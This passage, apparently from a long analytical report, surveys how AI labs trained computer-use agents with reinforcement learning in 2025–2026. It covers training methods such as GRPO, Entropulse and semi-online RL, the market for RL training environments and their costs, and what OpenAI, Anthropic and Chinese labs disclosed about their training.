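Here i numbers the attempts in a group, j numbers the steps in an attempt, and N is the total number of steps. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives an action, divided by the probability it gave when it made the attempt. The clip function keeps that ratio within ε of 1. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The advantage A is still the reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation, but the group now consists of steps instead of whole attempts.

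Every correctly formatted step that helped a successful attempt earns a reward of 1, and every step of a failed attempt earns 0. The paper does not explain how the system identifies the steps that helped, so the following example assumes that every step of a successful attempt did.

| Attempt | Steps | Result | Reward per step | Advantage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Success | 1 | +1.41 |
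| 2 | 6 | Success | 1 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | Failure | 0 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 10 | Failure | 0 | −0.71 |

Ten of the 30 steps earn a reward, so the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47. Suppose the model opened the right menu in attempt 1, an action it had given a 30% probability. The positive advantage raises that probability. With ε at 0.2, the increase stops at 36%, where ρ reaches 1.2. Training lowers the probability of an action from attempt 3 from 20%, but only to 16%. These limits keep four attempts from changing the model too much. Actual changes are usually smaller, and they also affect similar actions on other screens.

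The method is crude because it rewards a pointless click in attempt 1 as much as the click that solved the task, and penalizes a sensible first step in attempt 3 as much as the mistake that made that attempt fail. Training relies on these errors averaging out over many groups.

ByteDance also tried GRPO for UI-TARS-2, but in preliminary tests PPO produced higher rewards and fluctuated less. ByteDance compared them only in its own set-up, and most of the other published systems in this section use GRPO.

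### Alternating practice with imitation

ComputerRL's agent stopped improving after a few hundred updates. It was trying fewer alternatives, so its attempts no longer differed enough for it to learn from them. Lai and colleagues measured this as a drop in entropy, the spread of probability over possible actions.

Their remedy, Entropulse, reused successful attempts from the whole first round of RL. Different versions of the model had made these attempts, so the solutions varied. The team fine-tuned the agent on a random selection of these attempts for each task, then started a second round of RL. The table shows OSWorld scores at each stage for a 14-billion-parameter model.

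| Stage | All tasks | Workflows across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| After imitation | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| After first RL round | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| After Entropulse | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| After second RL round | 45.8% | 27.2% |

Imitation added about 17 points, and the later stages together added about 14. The second round of RL helped most with workflows across several programs, where APIs had helped GPT-4o least. When Lai and colleagues ran the second round without Entropulse, the agent earned lower rewards in training. They did not give an OSWorld score for that version, so Entropulse's effect on the benchmark is less certain.

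A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, scored highest at 48.1%. Zhipu used the same method in building its agent, AutoGLM. This counts as stated RL for Zhipu under the grades set out earlier, as the UI-TARS-2 report does for ByteDance.

### Recorded attempts in place of live practice

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, describes semi-online RL, a method meant to give a model some of the benefit of practice without running machines for it to practice on. The model works through a recording of an expert completing a task on a phone. It sees the first screenshot and chooses an action. If the action matches the expert's, the system shows the next screenshot from the recording. If it doesn't match, the system substitutes the expert's action and continues, up to a set number of substitutions.

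Ordinary training on recordings also shows the model an expert's screens, but with the expert's earlier actions as the history. In UI-S1 the history contains the model's own reasoning and actions, as it would in real use. The reward for each step is

r = 0.1 × (correct format) + 0.4 × (right type of action) + 0.5 × (exact match)

where each part counts only if the previous ones are right. The model also gets credit for what follows, at half the value for each further step. Three perfect steps in a row therefore give the first one 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. This makes the reward far less sparse than a single score at the end.

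On AndroidWorld, which runs live phone apps, the base model completed 14.9% of tasks. Imitation raised this to 21.7%, while ordinary RL on recordings reached only 15.7%. Semi-online RL reached 30.4% by itself and 34.0% after imitation. The best result is 19.1 points above the base model's score, or 12.0 points above the 22.0% the base model scored with a different prompt.

In the final set-up, the system corrected mistakes by inserting the expert's action with no explanation. When another AI model wrote a reason for each inserted action, the score fell from 34.0% to 24.6%, lower than with no corrections at all. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the two models' styles of reasoning.

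Recordings still can't fully replace practice. The system counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong, even if it would also have worked. It also corrects each mistake immediately, so the model never sees the screen its wrong click would have produced and can't learn to recover.

### Single steps or whole tasks

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared the two approaches directly. Researchers from the company StepFun and several universities built a simulated app in which each page shows unfamiliar icons with random names, and each icon leads to another page. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6.

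They trained a 7-billion-parameter model first by imitation, then with one of two kinds of RL. In single-turn RL, the model chose one action at a time from a prepared history and got a reward for each. In multi-turn RL, it moved through the app by itself for up to about 12 steps and got a reward only if it reached the target. The table gives success rates on a part of the map kept for testing.

| Length of route | Imitation only | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL |
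|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 59.7% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| All 2,162 tasks | 14.3% | 17.2% | 17.5% |

Multi-turn training did no better than single-turn training on routes of up to four steps. It did better on longer routes, but the overall difference was about five tasks out of 2,162. With five tries at each task, the advantage was clearer, at 25.2% against 22.3%, which suggests that the model had learned to explore.

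On static tests that used familiar parts of the map, multi-turn training scored much lower, at 67% against 98%. The researchers take this as a sign that multi-turn training avoided memorisation. Another possible reason is that static tests compare each action with a reference answer, so a model that explores loses points for a detour even if it would have reached the goal.

Multi-turn training took about 36 processor-hours, compared with 48 for single-turn training, because the simulated app had its screens ready and responded within milliseconds. Real programs respond more slowly. The benefit of multi-turn training also shrank outside the simulation. After further training on real interfaces, the multi-turn model completed 15.5% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and the single-turn model completed 14.7%, a difference of one task.

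The same study found that too much imitation training can make RL less effective. Models trained on the imitation data once ended up with higher rewards in single-turn RL than models trained on it up to five times. The researchers think that longer imitation training made the models' behavior too rigid.

### Choosing what to practise

In July 2026 the Tsinghua and Zhipu team published *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ComputerRL. The paper reports that a model with 9 billion parameters completed 68.7% of OSWorld tasks, close to the 72.4% that people manage. Unlike ComputerRL, it used only a mouse and keyboard. The team concentrated on getting more out of each attempt.

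One AI agent proposed a task and a program to check it, a second looked for flaws in the wording and logic, and a third tried the task on a real machine to see whether the check gave the right answer. After some initial training, the system adjusted the difficulty based on the model's attempts. When the model failed, the system found the step where it first went wrong and split the task into easier parts. When the model succeeded, the system combined similar tasks into a harder one. This produced more than 24,000 tasks with checks, and a refined set of nearly 3,000 for RL.

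The team then tried to avoid groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since these teach the model nothing. The system keeps a running estimate p of the model's success rate on each task and chooses tasks with a weight of

w = exp( −(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²) )

A task that the model completes half the time has a weight of 1. At a success rate of 25% the weight is 0.61, and at 10% it is 0.28. The system chooses a fifth of each batch without using the weights, so that it keeps training on other tasks. Before RL begins, it drops tasks with success rates outside a set range, such as 10% to 90%.

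For the third improvement, Lv and colleagues kept a window of recent screenshots and replaced older ones with text. Keeping every screenshot makes a long attempt slow to process, but treating each step as a separate training example multiplies the number of examples. With a window of five, a 50-step attempt produces about ten examples instead of 50. Training ran 2.83 times as fast as with one example per step.

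Scores rose from ComputerRL's 48.1% to 68.7% in eleven months, but better training accounts for only part of the gain. The new system started from Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent model from Alibaba that was probably better at reading screens before this training.

### The 2025 objections against these results

| System | Model size (parameters) | RL practice material | Machines | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
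| UI-TARS-2 | 230 billion, 23 billion active | Web questions, tasks on 690 sites, games | Several thousand virtual machines | Not stated |
| ComputerRL | 9 and 14 billion | Desktop tasks with checks | Over 1,000 virtual machines | Not stated |
| UI-S1 | 7 billion | 1,000 samples from recordings | None for training | 32 graphics processors |
| GUI Exploration Lab | 7 billion | Simulated navigation tasks | Simulated screens | 36 processor-hours |
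| ScaleCUA | 9 billion | Nearly 3,000 desktop tasks | Over 100 containers for writing tasks | Speed tests on 2 to 8 servers |

The cost of computing was not a serious barrier, at least for models of this size. Wang and colleagues used 23,040 processor-hours for CUA-Gym, which is still the most complete figure. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $69,000. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $7 million, which is small next to base models costing hundreds of millions. These sums leave out salaries, virtual machines and failed experiments.

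The engineering took more effort than Douglas's "slightly harder" implies. ByteDance and Zhipu both had to build their own systems to run thousands of machines, and much of that work had nothing to do with AI. But it didn't take a huge team, as the ComputerRL paper has ten authors, six of whom did the work as interns at Zhipu. Costs are also falling. *CUA-Sandbox* saved memory by reusing running machines, and its success rates were similar to or better than those in separate containers.

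Patel was partly right about data. No large collection of recordings existed, and nearly all of these systems needed imitation before RL. ByteDance paid people to make recordings, while ComputerRL and CUA-Gym copied successful attempts by commercial models. Copying is cheap only because other companies had already trained models that could use a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have relied on it to the same extent in 2024, so the cost of these later projects is a low estimate of what it cost to go first.

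Patel's warning about long rollouts has been tested less. ScaleCUA's team tuned its training with attempts of at most 50 steps, and most OSWorld tasks take minutes. ByteDance's method updates the model without waiting for the slowest attempt, but at CUA-Gym's pace the model would change about 17 times during a two-hour attempt. The attempt would then show what an outdated version did, making it less useful for training.

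Patel also expected simple ideas to take a long time to get working. The central algorithms here, PPO and GRPO, existed before computer-use agents became popular, which supports Douglas's view. Getting them to work on long tasks took many adjustments, including value-model pretraining, Entropulse and careful task selection. Teams worked these out in months rather than the years Patel feared.

It is harder to tell how far these results apply to the larger closed models. Lu and colleagues tested semi-online RL without imitation at three sizes. On AndroidWorld it added 8 points to a model with 3 billion parameters, 16 at 7 billion and 11 at 32 billion, so the benefit did not disappear as the model grew. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026), from a company in Shanghai, described models with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all of which scored higher on desktop and web tasks after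 RL and fine-tuning on long tasks.

A larger model takes longer to choose each action, and choosing actions already accounts for much of the time. UI-TARS-2 needed 4.0 seconds per step. ByteDance cut this to 2.5 by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered its OSWorld score by three points. But a stronger model succeeds more often from the start, so it wastes fewer attempts on tasks it cannot yet do. It will also run out of useful short tasks sooner and need longer ones.

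When the model can't finish a long task, NorthCUA saves the state of the software at each milestone the model has reached, so later attempts can start from there. NorthCUA used this method to collect examples for imitation, but it could also shorten practice in RL. Each milestone needs its own check, so longer tasks require writing more checks.

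## Where labs put money and staff, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, frontier labs have bought much of their practice software, tasks and scoring programs from outside companies. These purchases give some idea of which skills the labs wanted to improve. They also help test Sholto Douglas's May 2025 argument that labs should assign their scarce researchers to coding first.

### How companies build copies for training

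Vendors start by copying a product's user interface. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that they hire developers overseas to reproduce sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to labs. A copy of Airbnb needs believable listings and prices, as well as working filters, while a copy of Excel needs enough of the program's functions for an agent to build a pivot table.

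Finance professionals, doctors and other experts then write tasks from their own fields. They describe the task, work out a solution and specify how to score an attempt. For the pivot table, a program can compare the agent's file with a reference solution. Vendors also combine products. An agent might work in a code editor and a browser, and a simulated colleague might message it on Slack halfway through to ask for a change.

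Labs outsource the copying of websites because it is routine software engineering that would slow down their own staff. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. One of them, Turing, had built over 1,000 by December 2025, including copies of Airbnb and the customer-service program Zendesk, and it supplied OpenAI, according to ForkLog.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at vendors and AI labs. One vendor's founder had seen labs move substantially more of the work in-house, which saves them the vendor's profit margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. The public record of purchases therefore leaves out a growing part of the work.

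AI coding agents can build these copies quickly, but not always well. One lab researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that vendors let an AI model write the site and barely check it. Better coding models may therefore speed up computer-use training less than one would expect from what Trenton Bricken of Anthropic has said about their productivity.

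### What the material costs

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its scoring program | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A lab's contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

These prices come from Kourabi and Patel and from Barber and Denain's interviews. Two founders also said a lab pays four to five times as much to be the only customer.

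The tasks usually cost more than the website. Creating them means deciding what the agent should do and how to tell whether it has done it. Barber and Denain say that one computer-use environment can support hundreds of tasks. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, 300 tasks cost $60,000 to $600,000, or 3 to 30 times the price of a $20,000 site.

Running the tasks is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells environments and uses this figure to argue that labs should pay more for good tasks, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But even a fifth of the $2,400 would add $480 to the price of each task.

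Programmers' existing tests make coding tasks easier to produce in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program. The system kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks. A second project, SWE-smith, created additional tasks by planting bugs in working code and checking that each one broke a test.

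Buying 21,336 hand-made tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $4.3 million to $43 million. A frontier lab can afford that, but it also needs people to write the tasks and check their quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up, and that managing experts was harder than finding them. This supports Douglas's view that people were scarcer than money.

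### What Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly spent

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, the largest figure for any lab. The investment firm Wing VC gave a much lower estimate in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026). It put Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars and expected that spending to grow three to five times in 2026. Even if spending started at $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to only $450 million.

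The Information's figure comes from a plan under discussion, which may have covered more kinds of environment, while Wing VC's is an estimate of contracts that Anthropic had already signed. Neither figure separates computer use from coding. Wing VC's estimate is probably closer to what Anthropic spent in 2025, although investors in this market have an incentive to predict rapid growth.

Either amount is small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. These figures imply that Anthropic spent about $14 billion between July 2025 and June 2026. A billion dollars of environments would be about 7% of that,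 although the total also includes the cost of running models for customers.

Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall. They report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Evidently, the price of website copies would not by itself have made a lab put off computer use.

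### The revenue from coding

Coding became a very large business while computer-use products were still unreliable. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which reports these figures from the prospectus, the company's early focus on training its models for coding attracted business customers.

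An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named the coding agent Claude Code as the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion. The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models* attributes that projection to Meta engineers' heavy use of Claude Code.

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", Quartz reported, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the meeting. Simo wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, particularly for business customers.

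These figures show that coding brought in revenue, but not that computer use would have brought in less with the same effort. No lab had built a reliable office agent, so customers could not buy one. Most of the revenue also came after Douglas gave his explanation. Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so in May of that year labs were acting partly on a forecast.

Labs had another commercial reason to prefer coding. A coding agent works mainly on files its customer owns, while a shopping agent depends on the shop's cooperation. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel note that shopping through an agent lets customers avoid Amazon's advertisements.

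### How coding speeds up research

Better coding models also help labs build their next models. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building a system that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI’s 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* describes the ambition to automate AI research as one reason OpenAI had focused so heavily on coding.

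By March 2026, OpenAI had made building an automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

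TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Anthropic has similar aims. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

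In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says*, 2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

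A speed-up of this size can make it reasonable to put other skills off. Suppose that good computer use would take two years of work at the old pace. A lab that spends a year on coding first, and then works 1.9 times as fast, finishes after

1 + 2/1.9 ≈ 2.05 years

A lab that waits loses less than a month and also has a much better coding model. This comparison favors waiting because it assumes the lab gains speed only by ignoring computer use for the whole year, although a large lab can work on both. It also assumes that the speed-up applies to computer-use research, where writing tasks and checking their quality still take many people.

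Computer use is less useful than coding for automating AI research. Researchers write code, launch training runs and read logs, and an agent can do nearly all of that without a mouse. So a lab trying to automate its own research would have had reason to favour coding even if computer use had earned as much revenue.

The wish to speed up research explains labs' choices in late 2025 and 2026 better than their choices in 2024, when faster research was mostly a hope. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, and Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code before Claude Code.

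### OpenAI's changes of direction

On 1 December 2025 Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and needed a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The memo's priorities included personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. Other work would have to wait, including autonomous AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources and The Information's earlier report. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) describes the delayed agents as shopping agents.

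The code red affected training as well as products. A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said a big part of it was "the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas within the models", as quoted by Fortune (2025). But none of these reports says that OpenAI cut computer-use training, and it may only have delayed the release of shopping agents. The memo is also poor evidence that coding displaced computer use, because the code red mainly benefited a consumer chatbot.

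The next change did favour coding. At the March 2026 meeting, Simo told staff that they must not miss their chance by being "distracted by side quests". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which work to cut back. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, and move its shopping features away from handling purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

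The confirmed changes were to products. Chen's involvement suggests that research priorities changed too, but OpenAI has not disclosed which projects lost staff or computing power.

OpenAI's shift toward business products could have either reduced or increased its work on computer use. EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* named Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, among the projects the company might scale back. The Decoder (2026) then reported a plan to combine Atlas with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in one desktop app, which would keep the browser close to the centre of the business. Companies that want help with office work also need agents that can operate office software, so a lab could drop consumer shopping while putting more effort into computer use.

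### Anthropic buys Vercept

Anthropic announced on 25 February 2026 that it had bought Vercept, a start-up founded in 2024 by former researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. Vercept's product, Vy, was an agent that could operate a remote MacBook. Vercept had raised more than $50 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude’s computer use features* (2026). Anthropic did not disclose the purchase price.

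Anthropic bought Vercept mainly for its people and research. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Vercept would close its product within weeks and that the team would work on improving Claude's computer use. The announcement names three founders, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, and says that their experience of how AI systems see and act within software fits some of Anthropic's hardest problems. Although Anthropic is known for coding, it also wrote that computer use lets Claude solve problems that are "impossible with code alone".

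The announcement does not mention RL or any other training method. It reports a large rise in Claude's OSWorld score, but Anthropic had released the model that achieved the higher score before it announced the deal. The Vercept team's work at Anthropic is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

Other labs also wanted Vercept's people. OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept* reports that Meta had already hired one of its founders. Anthropic was still investing in coding as well, and bought Bun in December 2025 to help expand Claude Code. The Vercept deal shows that Anthropic valued computer use enough to buy a specialist team, but it provides little evidence of how the company divided its own staff, which had grown to about 5,300 people by the end of September 2026.

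### Had labs stopped neglecting computer use?

The labs' spending suggests instead that computer use was already a priority by late 2025. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that it had been "high on the priority list for some time" at Anthropic. They also reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were buying environments mainly for coding and computer use. OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies, and Wing VC named coding and computer use as the first two markets to reach large scale.

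Demand for training environments grew quickly in 2026. The Information's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data, Reaches $750 Million Valuation* reports that Fleet, which sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million in under a year. Fleet annualises revenue by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so it sold about $15 million of environments in that quarter. The figures come from one person who knows about the company's fundraising.

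This makes it hard to argue that labs were still ignoring computer use by the end of 2025. If computer use continued to lag after labs began spending heavily on it, Douglas's explanation, a lack of effort, can't be the whole reason, although new environments take time to improve a model.

But coding still came first. Kourabi and Patel found that coding environments were most in demand, and they believe buyers were acquiring failed start-ups just to turn their private code into training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected most near-term growth to come from coding and "enterprise workflows", such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder said labs concentrate on what is valuable and what they can measure, which is close to Douglas's account.

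Enterprise workflows also include more than computer use. An agent can update a customer record by clicking through the program or by sending a command through the program's API. Training on a copied website does not always teach a model to use a screen, either. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent searches a copy of Airbnb by reading a structured text version of the page and choosing elements from it. Sales of app copies therefore overstate how much labs spent on training models to use screenshots and mouse control.

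Another reason spending is a poor measure of relative effort is that labs can turn public code into thousands of tasks automatically, but have to build or buy copies of office software. A lab could therefore spend more on computer-use environments than on coding environments and still train far more on coding. Google's purchases might understate its interest in computer use, because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and could train on them without buying copies.

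Purchases also don't show how a lab uses an environment. One vendor's employee estimated that requests for RL environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, so most were probably meant for training. But labs also use environments to produce successful attempts for a model to imitate, and one founder said it would be "pretty hard" to know how much customers used them for this and how much for RL. Labs reuse environments for later models, so a year with few purchases could still include a lot of training.

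The most important missing figure is the share of computing power that labs devote to each skill. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training (all training after pretraining) used less than 5% as much computing power as pretraining for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and around 5% as much for Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither estimate separates computer use from mathematics, coding or conversation.

OpenAI's September 2026 report gives unusually detailed data on RL compute, but breaks it down only by model. After new security restrictions in August, compute for its Astra models fell by 59.2% in a week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. The report does not give the share that went to coding or computer use. Even OpenAI might find that share hard to calculate, because a single training task can require an agent to read a Slack message, search a website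 and edit code.

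## What each lab has disclosed since February 2025

Labs' purchases of practice software show that they wanted better computer use, but their own statements are better evidence of how they trained it. Since February 2025, OpenAI has described reinforcement learning (RL) on whole computer-use tasks. Anthropic's clearest statement about RL covers only resistance to attacks, and most public information about Google concerns its products. Several Chinese companies have published much more.

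The table uses the four grades set out earlier, from stated RL down to suggested training. Brackets mark statements that cover only part of the skill.

| Company | Date | What became public | Evidence of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Operator moves from GPT-4o to o3 | Implied training (stated for safety) |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, and an interview with its team | Stated RL |
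| OpenAI | March 2026 | GPT-5.4, a general model with built-in computer use | Implied training |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | Codex operates Mac apps | Implied training |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Implied training |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | Implied training |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Patent on recording people's actions, originally Adept's | Suggested training |
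| Anthropic | November 2025 | RL on simulated web pages | Stated RL (for resisting attacks) |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Claude Cowork and Claude Code operate desktops | Implied training |
| Google | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a separate model | Implied training |
| Google | June 2026 | Computer use built into Gemini 3.5 Flash | Implied training (stated for safety) |
| Amazon | Undated | Research post on training data for web agents | Implied training |
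| Meta | By February 2026 | Hires a founder of the computer-use start-up Vercept | Suggested training |
| ByteDance | September 2025 | UI-TARS-2 report | Stated RL |
| Zhipu AI | August 2025 | ComputerRL paper | Stated RL |
| Alibaba | 2025 | UI-S1 paper | Stated RL (on recordings of phone use) |
| Alibaba | 2026 | CUA-Gym paper | Stated RL |

The table does not cover Microsoft, xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it does not show whether they trained models to use computers. The dates show when information became public, which may be long after training began.

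### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) explained that the new version received extra safety training for computer use, which taught it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. OpenAI did not explain how it had taught this version to operate a browser. Developers using the API stayed on the GPT-4o version.

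On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, a product that reads widely online and writes long reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Operator could click and type but could not write a detailed report, while deep research could not log in to a site or filter its results. Many of the requests people gave Operator suited deep research better. The new agent had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal and access to APIs, all on one virtual computer. It could download a file in the browser, edit it in the terminal and then view the result in the browser.

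Three members of the team, Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, described the training in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Sun said that OpenAI used the same RL technique as for its first reasoning model, o1. The team put the tools in one virtual machine, wrote hard tasks that required them, and rewarded the model for completing a task correctly and efficiently. They did not tell the model when to use which tool. In Sun's example of booking a restaurant, the trained agent would first research places in the text browser, then switch to the visual browser to look at photos of the food and check for free tables, because booking pages often need a full browser to load.

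The interview is relevant to the disagreement between Dwarkesh Patel and Sholto Douglas over whether computer use needs its own training method. Sun said the same algorithm had worked for o1's reasoning, deep research and now computer use. He thought OpenAI could fairly reliably improve a model on any task whose result it could grade. Fulford added that RL needed very little data compared with pretraining, so the team could put together small sets of high-quality tasks.

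This supports Douglas's view that labs mainly needed new practice environments. But the team was promoting a product it had just launched, and Fulford also expected to need "other things too". The agent still had trouble picking a date from a calendar menu.

Running the machines was difficult, and Sun named stability as one of the biggest challenges. Deep research had trained with a browser and Python, which OpenAI had used for some time, while the new agent needed a whole computer for each attempt. Training sometimes failed, and Chu described websites going down during training, or reaching capacity limits when so many machines visited them.

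Chu guessed that there were thousands of machines, while Sun spoke of hundreds of thousands running at once. One of them may have misspoken, or they may have been describing different stages of the work. The higher figure is possible for a company of OpenAI's size, since 100,000 machines would need about 260 terabytes of memory at the 2.6 gigabytes that *CUA-Sandbox* measured for each OSWorld machine. But the lower figure is close to the several thousand machines that ByteDance reported, so the interview does not establish that OpenAI trained on a much larger scale than its Chinese competitors.

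The reward may also have limited how much the agent practised using a screen. Reading text or running a command is usually quicker than clicking through pages, so a model rewarded for efficiency should learn to click only when it has to. Even a very large training run for ChatGPT agent could therefore have included only a modest amount of computer use. OpenAI has not published how often the model used the visual browser during training.

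### A small team and a long preparation

In the interview, Chu also said the computer-use research team had around six to eight people, and Fulford said deep research had three or four for most of its existence. The two teams, roughly nine to twelve researchers in total, had been working as one group for a few months. A separate team of engineers and designers built the product, and some of them helped train the model.

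This fits Douglas's claim, made two months before the launch, that no lab had a thousand people working as hard as they could on computer use. If OpenAI's numbers are typical, other labs also had far fewer. The figure leaves out everyone who trained the base model, maintained the machines or supplied tasks from outside the company. A larger team might not have made faster progress, since a small group may have been enough for the work OpenAI could usefully do at the time.

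Chu said that his team had spent the past two or three years getting the model to the basic level that RL requires, where it could reason about a page and understand what was on it. Counting back from July 2025 puts the start of this work between mid-2022 and mid-2023, well before the first press report of the agent in February 2024.

OpenAI therefore seems to have worked on computer use while delaying RL for it, as one would expect if sparse rewards were the main obstacle. But Chu was speaking from memory, and some of the work he had in mind may have been general training in reading images.

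OpenAI's later announcements contain much less about training. In April 2026 the company updated its coding agent, Codex, to see, click and type in any app on a Mac. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes how several agents could work in the background, each with its own cursor, while the user carried on in other apps, but it includes nothing about training.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Computer use was prominent enough in the launch to reach the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and "big bets" in pretraining, RL and alignment, and also mentions targeted training for professional environments. This comes close to stated RL, but OpenAI does not connect the RL to computer use specifically, so the entry counts only as implied training. Still, it would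 be surprising if OpenAI had stopped using a method that its own team had praised a year earlier.

### Anthropic's clearest statement about RL

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic began testing a browser extension with 1,000 subscribers, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers. Its staff had tried early versions on calendars, emails and routine expense reports.

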